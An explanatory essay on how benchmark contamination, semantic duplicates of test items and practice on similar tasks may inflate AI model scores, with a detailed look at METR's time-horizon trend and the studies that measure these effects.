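Counting only fully acceptable results can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. That rises to 11% if the chance is 80%, and to 60% if the chance is 95%. Real requirements differ in difficulty, and the last few are probably the hardest, so full success could come later than this suggests. But models could improve steadily for a long time without fully meeting the standard on any task, then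 meet it on many tasks within a short time.

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So when Epoch found that no model met the standard on any task, the set no longer included one that AI could usually do. Removing it was reasonable for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means that the number of tasks passed can stay at zero while agents take over more of the work.

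### What fresh work protects against

A model's training data can't contain an exact copy of private work that arose after its training. For this reason, *AI as Normal Technology*, a publication by researchers including members of the Princeton reliability team, tested agents on unpublished research. In its *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. They couldn't have learned the answers in training or looked them up online. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas because of poor data and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

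The protection is weaker against near-equivalents in the training data. Epoch does many of its tasks regularly and publishes the results, so a model may have trained on dozens of earlier Epoch charts and articles. An AI company can also train on its own private work. OpenAI could train a model on its code and records of its researchers' past sessions, and a new request may closely resemble an old one. That would help OpenAI's researchers, but the same success rate might not hold at another company.

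Fresh work also makes results harder to compare. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun March's tasks with October's agents. The difference between Google's nine minutes and OpenAI's 16 could come from the agents, the staff, the kinds of work or the way each company estimated task length. The unpublished-paper study has only two cases, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Epoch's test compares models more fairly within each round, because they all attempt the same tasks. To measure change over time, a company could give each month's new tasks to both an old agent and the current one. If the old agent's success rate also rose, the tasks would have become easier or better suited to agents.

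## How much does overlap with training data raise a score?

Published benchmarks, unlike new private work, can end up in a model's training data word for word. To measure how much such copies raise a score, researchers can train a model from scratch on text that includes a known number of copies of some test questions, then compare its scores on those questions and on similar ones they left out.

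### What a few copies are worth

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks into training text. They inserted each question between 4 and 144 times, at random points, and kept 10,000 other questions out. They first had to remove some questions because every benchmark contained near-identical questions, or passages that answered another question.

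The table shows the success rates of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). This ratio, named after the Chinchilla model, is a well-known rule for getting the most out of a computing budget.

| Parameters | Questions left out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

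Four copies of a question added 6 percentage points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest. Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could add as much as 3 points, although one copy of 10,000 questions makes up only about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text. They got this estimate by dividing up the effect of several copies. In early experiments with single copies, the difference was usually one or two points, which was within their margin of error.

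Overlap raises a score more in larger models and less in models trained on more text. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of a test question added 5 points in the smallest model and 20 in the largest. In the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

### How later training erases the advantage

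The advantage shrinks because models forget. Bordt and colleagues showed this by inserting all the copies early in training, then continuing with fresh text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. Complete forgetting required fresh text, since some of the advantage remained when they instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

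They found much the same in OLMo-7B, a larger model whose training data is public. Four copies of each question raised its success rate by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of this gain had disappeared. Many recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule requires. Llama 3 70B, for example, trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in such runs it quite likely doesn't matter whether the training text included a particular question.

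That conclusion is safest for copies that appear early and then stop. In the same experiments, copies spread evenly through training had the strongest effect. If people keep reposting a popular benchmark, its copies will be spread evenly once a developer shuffles the corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested spread-out copies in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. Four copies added about one point, but 144 copies still added 19 points.

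Later text also can't erase copies that enter at the very end of training. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3, a newer model in the same family, contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles. The model's reported ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, which was the last stage of training. Spiesberger and colleagues think the duplicates probably caused the rise, but it is hard to be sure because the previous stage had raised the score by 10 points with no duplicates in its data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

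Contamination can therefore have a large effect in one experiment and none in another. *The Contamination Paradox* (Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the model's capacity to memorise the test and its incentive to do so. Capacity grows with the model's number of parameters. Incentive is how much memorising the test would reduce the model's overall prediction error in training, which depends on the test's share of the training text. Twelve copies of a test of half a million tokens make up about 0.04% of a corpus of 15.5 billion tokens, but only 0.00004% of a corpus of 15 trillion. The incentive is about a thousand times weaker in the larger corpus, though a model trained on that much text usually has more capacity.

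Experiments with larger models fit this account. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and planted texts, including test questions, in the training data. The models memorised a text better when it made up a larger share of the corpus. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) analysed the same models and found that the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller corpus was the most sensitive to a few copies, while the 1-billion-parameter model with the larger corpus needed many copies to gain much. The results for few copies are less certain, because the effect of four copies was about as large as the differences in difficulty between groups of questions, around 4 to 5 points.

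### Memorising whole solutions

A model has to memorize less to pick an answer from a list than to write out a solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied written solutions in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026, first presented in 2025). They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. With zero to ten copies, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their success rate jumped.

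For the largest of these models, 100 copies of MATH made up about 2% of the training text. Reaching the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 200,000 copies, which nobody would include by accident. But a model with far more parameters would probably memorise the test from a much smaller share, so the 100-copy figure doesn't apply to current models.

Success with memorised solutions also fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. These models were too small to solve competition problems by any other means, whereas a larger model would keep whatever real skill it had. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), versions of Llama 2 that had trained on test questions scored 19 points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase, after subtracting the clean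 model's gap. As the title indicates, such inflation rarely changes which model ranks above another, but it still matters to someone who wants to know how often a model will be right.

Randomness in the output also makes memorised solutions harder to reproduce. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved success for lightly contaminated models and cut it by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. The drop was larger for longer solutions. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the same change cut success by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

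The reason is the same one that makes long tasks hard for agents. A model that recites a solution can go wrong at every token, so there is a hazard rate per token. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues describe it as

hazard at token t = E + A × t^(−α)

E is a constant risk, while the other term falls as the model recites more of the solution, and α sets how fast it falls. If E were 1% and the other term zero, the model would complete 37% of 100-token solutions but only 2% of 400-token ones. With enough copies, E falls almost to zero and α rises above 1. The risk then falls so quickly that the model's chance of reciting a whole solution is about the same at any length.

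This makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for success on most long agent tasks. The agent has to respond to files and error messages that may differ with each run. If overlap with training data helps on such tasks, it more likely helps through practice on similar problems.

In these experiments, the researchers measured the loss on the reference solutions, which falls as a model assigns them higher probability. They also estimated the lowest loss that training on clean text could reach, even with unlimited computing power. Almost every model that had trained on at least one copy of MATH got below that floor. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because models with one copy solved no more problems than models with none, and the floor is an extrapolation from very small models.

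Further training can hide or remove contamination. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of practice problems, the loss on the test fell for models with fewer than ten copies of the test in their training data and rose for models with more. The heavily contaminated models were learning to handle new problems but forgetting the solutions they had memorised. A model might therefore have improved even if its test result gets worse after fine-tuning.

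### The same problem in other words

MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, includes the task "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure." The function should turn [1, [2, [3, 4]]] into [1, 2, 3, 4]. The benchmark's solution keeps a pile of unfinished lists, takes one element at a time from the end, and reverses the result when the pile is empty. Olmo 3's training data contains another function for the same job, which goes through the elements in order and calls itself whenever it finds a nested list. Its notes describe the output as "A flattened list of all elements".

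Someone who has studied either function can write the other, so Spiesberger and colleagues count the pair as semantic duplicates. A filter that compares words finds almost nothing in common, because the variable names differ, the lines come in a different order, and the descriptions share only a few scattered words. Published filters typically look for a shared run of 10 to 20 words or tokens. The MBPP task is ten words long, so a filter that requires 13 matching words would miss even an exact copy of that sentence on its own.

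Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on reworded test questions, and Riddell and colleagues (2024) compared how often coding problems had duplicates in training data with how well models solved them. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, both groups showed that semantic duplicates exist and raise scores on the duplicated items. Neither group tested whether the gain spreads to other items in the same benchmark.

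Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, consisting of a 1% sample of the pretraining corpus and all the data from later stages. They used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, they took the closest matches from each of five datasets. An AI judge labeled which matches were true duplicates, and a stronger model checked those labeled as duplicates.

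They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 76% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. They found none for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries in which the model has to identify the killer.

These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements differed and only the underlying method was the same. One MBPP task asks for the volume of a sphere, and the text counted as its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language. That function returns an answer a quarter too small, because the language rounds 4/3 down to 1. It would be odd to call a model contaminated because it had learned the formula for a sphere. MBPP consists largely of elementary exercises like this, and any large collection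 of code will include most of them.

The CodeForces figure is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes. For each problem, the researchers checked the top 100 matches in each of five datasets, or 500 texts in total. If the process wrongly accepted one text in 1,000, about 39% of the problems without a true duplicate would still appear to have one. A check against 190 hand-labelled pairs is too small to rule out an error rate that low. But the judge also missed 30% of one kind of true CodeForces duplicate, and the search covered only a hundredth of the pretraining corpus, so Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. That claim is convincing for MBPP, where checking only the closest match already gave 90%, but less so for CodeForces, where it gave 28%.

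Existing filters would have caught few of these pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt the published methods, the best single one removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all of them together removed 11%. For MBPP, together they removed 0.6%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, so low rates are partly to be expected, and they don't show how much filtering removes from raw data. Of nine model releases the researchers surveyed, only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a check based on meaning, and it doesn't describe the method.

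### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how semantic duplicates affect a score. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a control benchmark for a similar skill to see whether any gain carried over.

For MuSR, they made the duplicates by having a model write a new story around the same facts and clues. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote different solutions. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced categories, such as colours with shapes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned to imitate for MuSR and ZebraLogic.

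| Benchmark and control | Fine-tuning data | Half trained on | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | Semantic duplicates (new story) | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Semantic duplicates (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
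| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the success rate rose by about 20 points on both halves while the control stayed flat, a pattern that Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. The equal gains on the two halves show that the model was not recalling answers. No training item duplicated anything in the unseen half, so the gain there must have come from practice on the same kind of mystery.

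Much of what the student model learned was probably its teacher's way of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92% of the MuSR mysteries, and its student reached 86 to 87%. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which solved 84%, the student reached only 81 to 83%. "Training on the test task" describes this result better than "contamination" does. Spiesberger and colleagues note that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) studied something related under that name.

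Fine-tuning on the texts in Olmo's data that were most similar to the test items, but not duplicates, barely helped, so the researchers argue that duplication caused the gains. But Olmo's data contained nothing much like a MuSR mystery, so even the closest texts offered no relevant practice. A fairer comparison would train the model on newly generated mysteries that match no test item. The results on the unseen half suggest this would help about as much as training on duplicates.

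The control result is also weaker evidence than it looks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, close to the 24% or so expected from random guessing. A test this hard for the model may not detect a modest improvement in its reasoning, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge.

The results on the other two benchmarks are less clear. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles produced no obvious gain, and the most heavily altered version lowered the success rate to 28%. Exact duplicates raised the rate on both halves of the benchmark, but the model had already trained on about half of the puzzles during reinforcement learning, so this result is hard to interpret. The control, ARC-Challenge, is a set of science questions, so a gain in solving logic puzzles might not show up there.

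The results on MBPP were nearly the opposite of shallow generalisation. Semantic duplicates raised the success rate by 7 points on the unseen half and by 12 points on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark. Exact duplicates raised it by 17 points on the half the model had trained on but did little elsewhere. The exact copies encouraged memorisation, while varied versions of the same exercises seem to have taught the model something more general about programming.

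### A more realistic dose

Fine-tuning on half a benchmark gives a model very concentrated exposure to it, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a rate of duplication meant to match what they had found in Olmo's data. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. To apply this rate to MuSR, they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. A second version used exact duplicates instead, and a third had no duplicates. The table gives the success rates after ten passes over the data.

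| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Trained on | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Trained on | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Trained on | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on unseen mysteries in all three models, and 13 to 17 points on the mysteries whose duplicates were in the training data. At least two thirds of the advantage therefore came from practice on this type of mystery, and the rest from having seen the particular problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), reported a gain of 13 to 19 points on held-out items in its abstract.

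The gain on unseen mysteries is direct evidence that secrecy only partly protects a benchmark such as METR's.

The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest evidence of the three. Halfway through fine-tuning, the contaminated and clean versions did equally well on unseen mysteries. The gap appeared later, partly because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against the clean version's halfway score, the gain would be 5 points instead of 11. The two Qwen models are better evidence because the semantic duplicates had already raised their success on unseen items by 5 and 13 points at the halfway point.

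The rate of duplicates in the experiment is also probably unrealistic. Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so they used the rate for MBPP, whose simple exercises are very common. They call this rate conservative. But if each of the 257 items in MBPP's test set had duplicates in 4 of every 10,000 training examples, about one training example in ten would duplicate something in MBPP, unless many examples matched several items at once. That seems high for general-purpose training data. In the experiment, duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of the examples, and the models went through them ten times. The gain of 10 to 11 points is better read as an estimate for benchmarks with very common tasks than as a typical figure.

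### Do larger models treat rewordings as copies?

Memorising MATH did not help the tiny models when the problems were reworded, but models of 7 to 9 billion parameters did gain from reworded MuSR mysteries. Model size may partly explain the difference, though the training methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested this by looking at gradients. A text's gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to change to raise the loss on that text fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If two texts have gradients g₁ and g₂, their similarity is

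similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|)

A similarity of 1 means that training on one text changes the weights in the same direction as training on the other. At 0, a small training step on one text does not improve predictions of the other. If the similarity is 0.3 and the gradients are equally long, a small step of plain gradient descent on one text improves predictions of the other 30% as much as the same step on the other text itself would.

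Kazdan and colleagues compared 1,000 web documents with altered versions of each, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In small models, a document and its translation were often no more similar than two unrelated documents, but in more capable models they were consistently more similar. The researchers conclude that rewordings act more like copies as models improve.

They also worked out what this does to a training set. Suppose it has n texts that express K different meanings equally often, and let ρ be the similarity between two texts with the same meaning. The training set is then worth about

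n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

independent texts. With 1,000 texts and 100 meanings, that is about 500 texts if ρ is 0.1 but only 167 if ρ is 0.5. The capable model gets less variety from the same data because it recognises more of the repetition. The same ability would let it gain more on a test item from a reworded version in its training data.

This last step is an inference, because Kazdan and colleagues measured gradients and loss but not benchmark scores. In their training experiments, they used exact repeats as a stand-in for rewordings because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise rewordings. A translation is also a much closer match than most of the CodeForces duplicates, which shared a method but not a problem statement. The finding makes it plausible that semantic duplicates raise scores more in larger models, but gives no estimate of how much.

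Larger corpora add to the effect. In samples of up to 100 million documents, the average document's closest neighbour became more similar as the sample grew, and above about 10 million documents the similarity rose faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus of AI-written text, this faster rise began at about a tenth of that size. Whether this alone could make scores rise over time is a separate question.

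### When overlap is the goal

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a basic objection to their own project, which is that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar problems. They could instead put every common task into the training data, and a model trained on everything people ask of it would be useful even if its generalisation were shallow.

The objection is right about routine work, such as the invoices that an agent handles well because it has trained on thousands like them. But a benchmark score can still rise without the agent getting better at a particular company's work. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of the tasks it has practised and 50% of the tasks it hasn't. If training covers 40% of a benchmark, the agent scores 66%. If the developer adds practice material until training covers 80% of the benchmark, the score rises to 82%. The agent did get better at the newly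 practised tasks, but if training covers 30% of a company's work both before and after the change, the agent's success rate there stays at 62%. That rate would also have risen if the new material had covered more of the company's work.

So the answer depends on whether the training data covers people's work as well as it covers the tests. There is reason to doubt this, because developers can easily collect or generate practice tasks in the style of a public benchmark, while much ordinary work is private, varied and hard to mark. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that covering common tasks is a valid aim, but they ask developers who pursue it to say so, since a test score usually implies that the test was separate from the training. They also warn that even perfect coverage of familiar cases may not be the same as handling new ones.

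That warning matters most for reliability. Even a mostly routine job sometimes includes an unusual case, such as an expense claim in two currencies for a trip cancelled halfway through. An agent that depends on practice is most likely to fail on such cases. Its owner could manage this if the agent flagged the cases it was likely to get wrong, but the weak discrimination scores in the Princeton study suggest that agents are still poor at this.

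## Could growing training data by itself produce a rising trend?

If training on similar problems raises a model's score, scores should rise as training data covers more of what the tests contain. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a proposal for research in late 2025, Leech asks what fraction of AI progress comes about this way. Later experiments by Spiesberger and Vazquez, who were on Leech's team, measured how duplicates affect a score but not how much duplicates have contributed to the trend.

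### From more data to more familiar tests

Training datasets have grown quickly. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists the size of the training data for 56 open models. Meta trained its largest Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in February 2023, Llama 2 on 2 trillion that July, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in April 2024, about a tenfold increase in 14 months. Roughly a year and a half later, Leech wrote of corpora of about 40 trillion tokens, less than a threefold increase.

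A larger corpus should contain matches, or near-equivalents, for more test items. Suppose a corpus of one trillion tokens has matches for 10% of a benchmark's items. If every item is equally likely to have a match, ten times as much text of the same kind would cover 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. In practice, coverage would grow more slowly, because the smaller corpus would already cover many of the common problems, and rare ones may never have a match. Each match would also be a tenth as large a share of the training text, and models learn less from a text when its share is smaller.

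Developers also change the mix of data, which can matter more than the amount. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures by testing the effect on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method. The researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a simple classifier to predict the scores for the whole corpus, and kept the top 10% of tokens. A corpus selected this way can be full of text that resembles the test even if it contains no test items.

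Developers deliberately build practice tasks for agents. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked its 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for matches in wording and meaning. Such a check is feasible for a small set of tasks, but not for trillions of tokens. Even a perfect check would not remove practice on the same kind of task, which produced most of the gain in the MuSR experiments.

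Measurements support several steps in this argument. Corpora have grown, Kazdan and colleagues found that texts have closer neighbours in larger corpora, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that near-equivalents of test items in the training data can raise scores. It is still a conjecture that the share of a typical benchmark with such near-equivalents has risen, and by enough to matter. Researchers could test this by searching the training data of successive versions of an open-data model, such as Olmo, for near-equivalents of the same test items. Using new questions doesn't avoid the problem, since Leech reports that at least 3 of the 15 questions in a 2025 mathematics competition had close variants online when people took the exam.

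### How much could a horizon grow?

Take again an agent that solves 90% of familiar tasks and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and suppose that these rates are for one-hour tasks and never change. When the familiar share of the test grows from 10% to 40%, the agent's success rate rises from 54% to 66%. Its odds of success rise from 1.17 to 1.94, a factor of 1.65, so the natural logarithm of the odds rises by 0.50. On a logistic curve where that logarithm falls by 0.6 with each doubling of task length (b is about 0.87 in METR's formula), the rise equals 0.50/0.6, or 0.84 doublings. The measured 50% horizon therefore grows 1.8-fold, even though the agent has not improved at unfamiliar tasks.

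The size of this effect is plausible. In the more realistic of the MuSR experiments, semantic duplicates multiplied the odds of success on unseen mysteries by 1.5 to 1.7. Murder mysteries are a poor stand-in for software tasks, but the same change in odds on a time-horizon test would multiply the horizon by 1.6 to 1.9. That is about six months of progress at the pace METR originally estimated, or less than four months at its newer estimate.

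The calculation assumes that extra familiarity multiplies the odds of success equally at every task length. Short exercises may gain more, because they are easier to write and more likely to turn up in training data by chance. The table shows results for an agent with a one-hour horizon, using a curve fitted through its results on 15-minute and four-hour tasks. In the last two rows, tasks of one length get the whole benefit, so their odds are multiplied by 1.65², or about 2.7.

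| Tasks that become more familiar | Success, 15-minute tasks | Success, 4-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 23% | 1 h | 12 min |
| Both lengths equally | 85% | 33% | 1 h 47 min | 22 min |
| Only short tasks | 90% | 23% | 1 h 30 min | 29 min |
| Only long tasks | 77% | 45% | 2 h 43 min | 10 min |

If mainly short tasks become familiar, the 80% horizon grows more than the 50% horizon. In METR's original data, the two horizons doubled at almost exactly the same pace, which is some evidence against a large contribution from overlap on short tasks. Overlap on long tasks would lengthen the 50% horizon more than the 80% horizon, and Claude Opus 4.5's results show this pattern. Noise and gaps in the agent's knowledge can also produce it, so the pattern is a reason to check the long tasks, not a sign that the model trained on them.

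### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders can't see how much a closed model has practised for a test, but they can train several open models for the same test and see whether the differences remain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this with their 56 base models, dividing them into those trained before and after November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention adding test-like material to pretraining. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and fitted

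A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the success rate, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from random guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank to within half a point of zero on both tests. When the researchers trained only some of the older models this way, those models gained a lead over the rest much like the one the newer models had held, and it disappeared once the rest received the same training.

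Memorised answers probably don't explain the newer models' original lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no lead when the researchers scored each model by the answer text to which it assigned the highest probability. When the same questions came with lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had apparently become better at lettered multiple-choice questions without having learned more of the answers.

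Some of the lead remained on harder tests. The lead disappeared on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MuSR, but fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. The practice data suited these tests less well. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, for instance, while most practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

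The newer models' advantage may still have been real. An older model that has just been trained on 600,000 mathematics problems may have learned some mathematics. If so, a newer model that learned it earlier really was better at the time. The study also compares models at equal computing power, which it calculates from the number of parameters and training tokens. A larger corpus therefore counts as more computing power, and any overlap it brings may not show up in θ. So the study is good evidence about changes in the kind of training data, but not about growth in its amount.

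In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave models practice while teaching them very little. They trained each model on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Before this practice, a base 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model scored 27 points lower on average than versions of it that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Afterwards, the gap almost vanished. The base model had seen only one correct answer, so it must already have been able to solve most of these problems.

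A model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did keep its lead after all the models had practised. This fits the MuSR results, where the student did better with a stronger teacher.

Giving models equal practice also makes their rankings more consistent across tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks. The order of a given pair of models matched across two benchmarks about 76% of the time without this training and about 88% with it (Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76). After the training, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. If the models had differed only in preparation, equal preparation should have removed most of the agreement between rankings. But the models had at most 14 billion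 parameters and the tests were mostly multiple-choice, and the experiment would be hard to repeat with closed agents on day-long tasks.

### How exposed are METR's tasks?

Most of METR's tasks are private. By METR's count, both the task and its solution are public for 15% of the Time Horizon 1.1 suite: 1 of the 66 short tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks, and all five machine-learning research problems. The public versions include a request not to train on them. METR requires companies that host open models not to retain data from the private tasks.

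Witkin estimates higher exposure. About 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions, but METR used only part of it. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the original suite to METR's risk ratings. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public problems without solutions. Witkin concludes that contamination could have raised scores on some tasks and not others, which would distort the trend as well as the level.

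*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* tests this by repeating the original analysis with only the fully private HCAST tasks, and finds slower progress. One of METR's authors replied that this left 32 of the 170 tasks, all too hard for models before GPT-4, and made the error bars about seven times wider. With METR's short private tasks added back, the doubling time was roughly eight months instead of seven, still with large error bars. The contributor also pointed out that "fully private" means only that METR knows of no leak, and that later models' training data can only contain more of the tasks than earlier models' did.

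In March 2026, METR ran the comparison on the newer suite. Removing the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, sometimes raising them, but Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from the five machine-learning research problems. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 50% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

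Training on the public tasks would produce this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that involve optimising a program. The suite has few long tasks, so removing several that a model solves will shorten its horizon whether or not they were in its training data. Even if the private figure is right, the trend changes little. Measured from GPT-4's four minutes, the doubling time up to Opus 4.6 becomes 5.2 months instead of 4.7.

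Practice on similar problems could also raise scores on the private tasks. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models at the time. It argues that a developer could raise its model's horizon by fine-tuning on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems, because one or two more successes would make a noticeable difference. A developer that wanted a better programming model might train on similar problems without thinking of METR. Removing the public tasks from the analysis can't show whether such training raised the scores on the private ones.

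Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs with estimates of how long each would take a person. They found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time than on their own tasks. Contamination could explain this, since the problems and their solutions are public. METR's explanation is that the time estimates assume someone who knows the code, and may understate a contractor's time most on the easier tasks. Suppose an easy repair labelled as five minutes takes a contractor 20 minutes, while a hard one labelled as four hours does take four hours. An agent that advances from the first to the second appears to improve 48-fold, but measured in contractors' time it improves 12-fold. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish between them from the difference in doubling times.

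### Why overlap can't explain the whole rise

The growth in horizons is too large for familiarity alone to explain. On the curve in the example, an agent with GPT-4's four-minute horizon would succeed at about 1% of unfamiliar 12-hour tasks. To give it Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, practice would have to raise that to 50%, multiplying the odds of success by about 90. The concentrated training on MuSR multiplied the odds of solving unseen mysteries by about three. That would lengthen a horizon almost fourfold, compared with the 180-fold growth from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. The share of tasks that are familiar also can't exceed 100%, so rising coverage can't sustain exponential growth indefinitely.

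The timing is also evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the amount of training text is the main cause. Among the models with known figures, training data grew fastest between 2023 and early 2024 and more slowly afterwards, whereas METR's horizons grew faster from 2024 onwards. The timing is not evidence against an effect from purpose-built practice tasks, which became more important as developers turned to reinforcement learning.

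Scores still rise with computing power when every model has had the same practice. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted their results, computing power accounted for almost all the remaining differences between models on both MMLU and GSM8K. Agents have also become more successful at OpenAI's internal research tasks, which arise after training, although part of that rise may be due to which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

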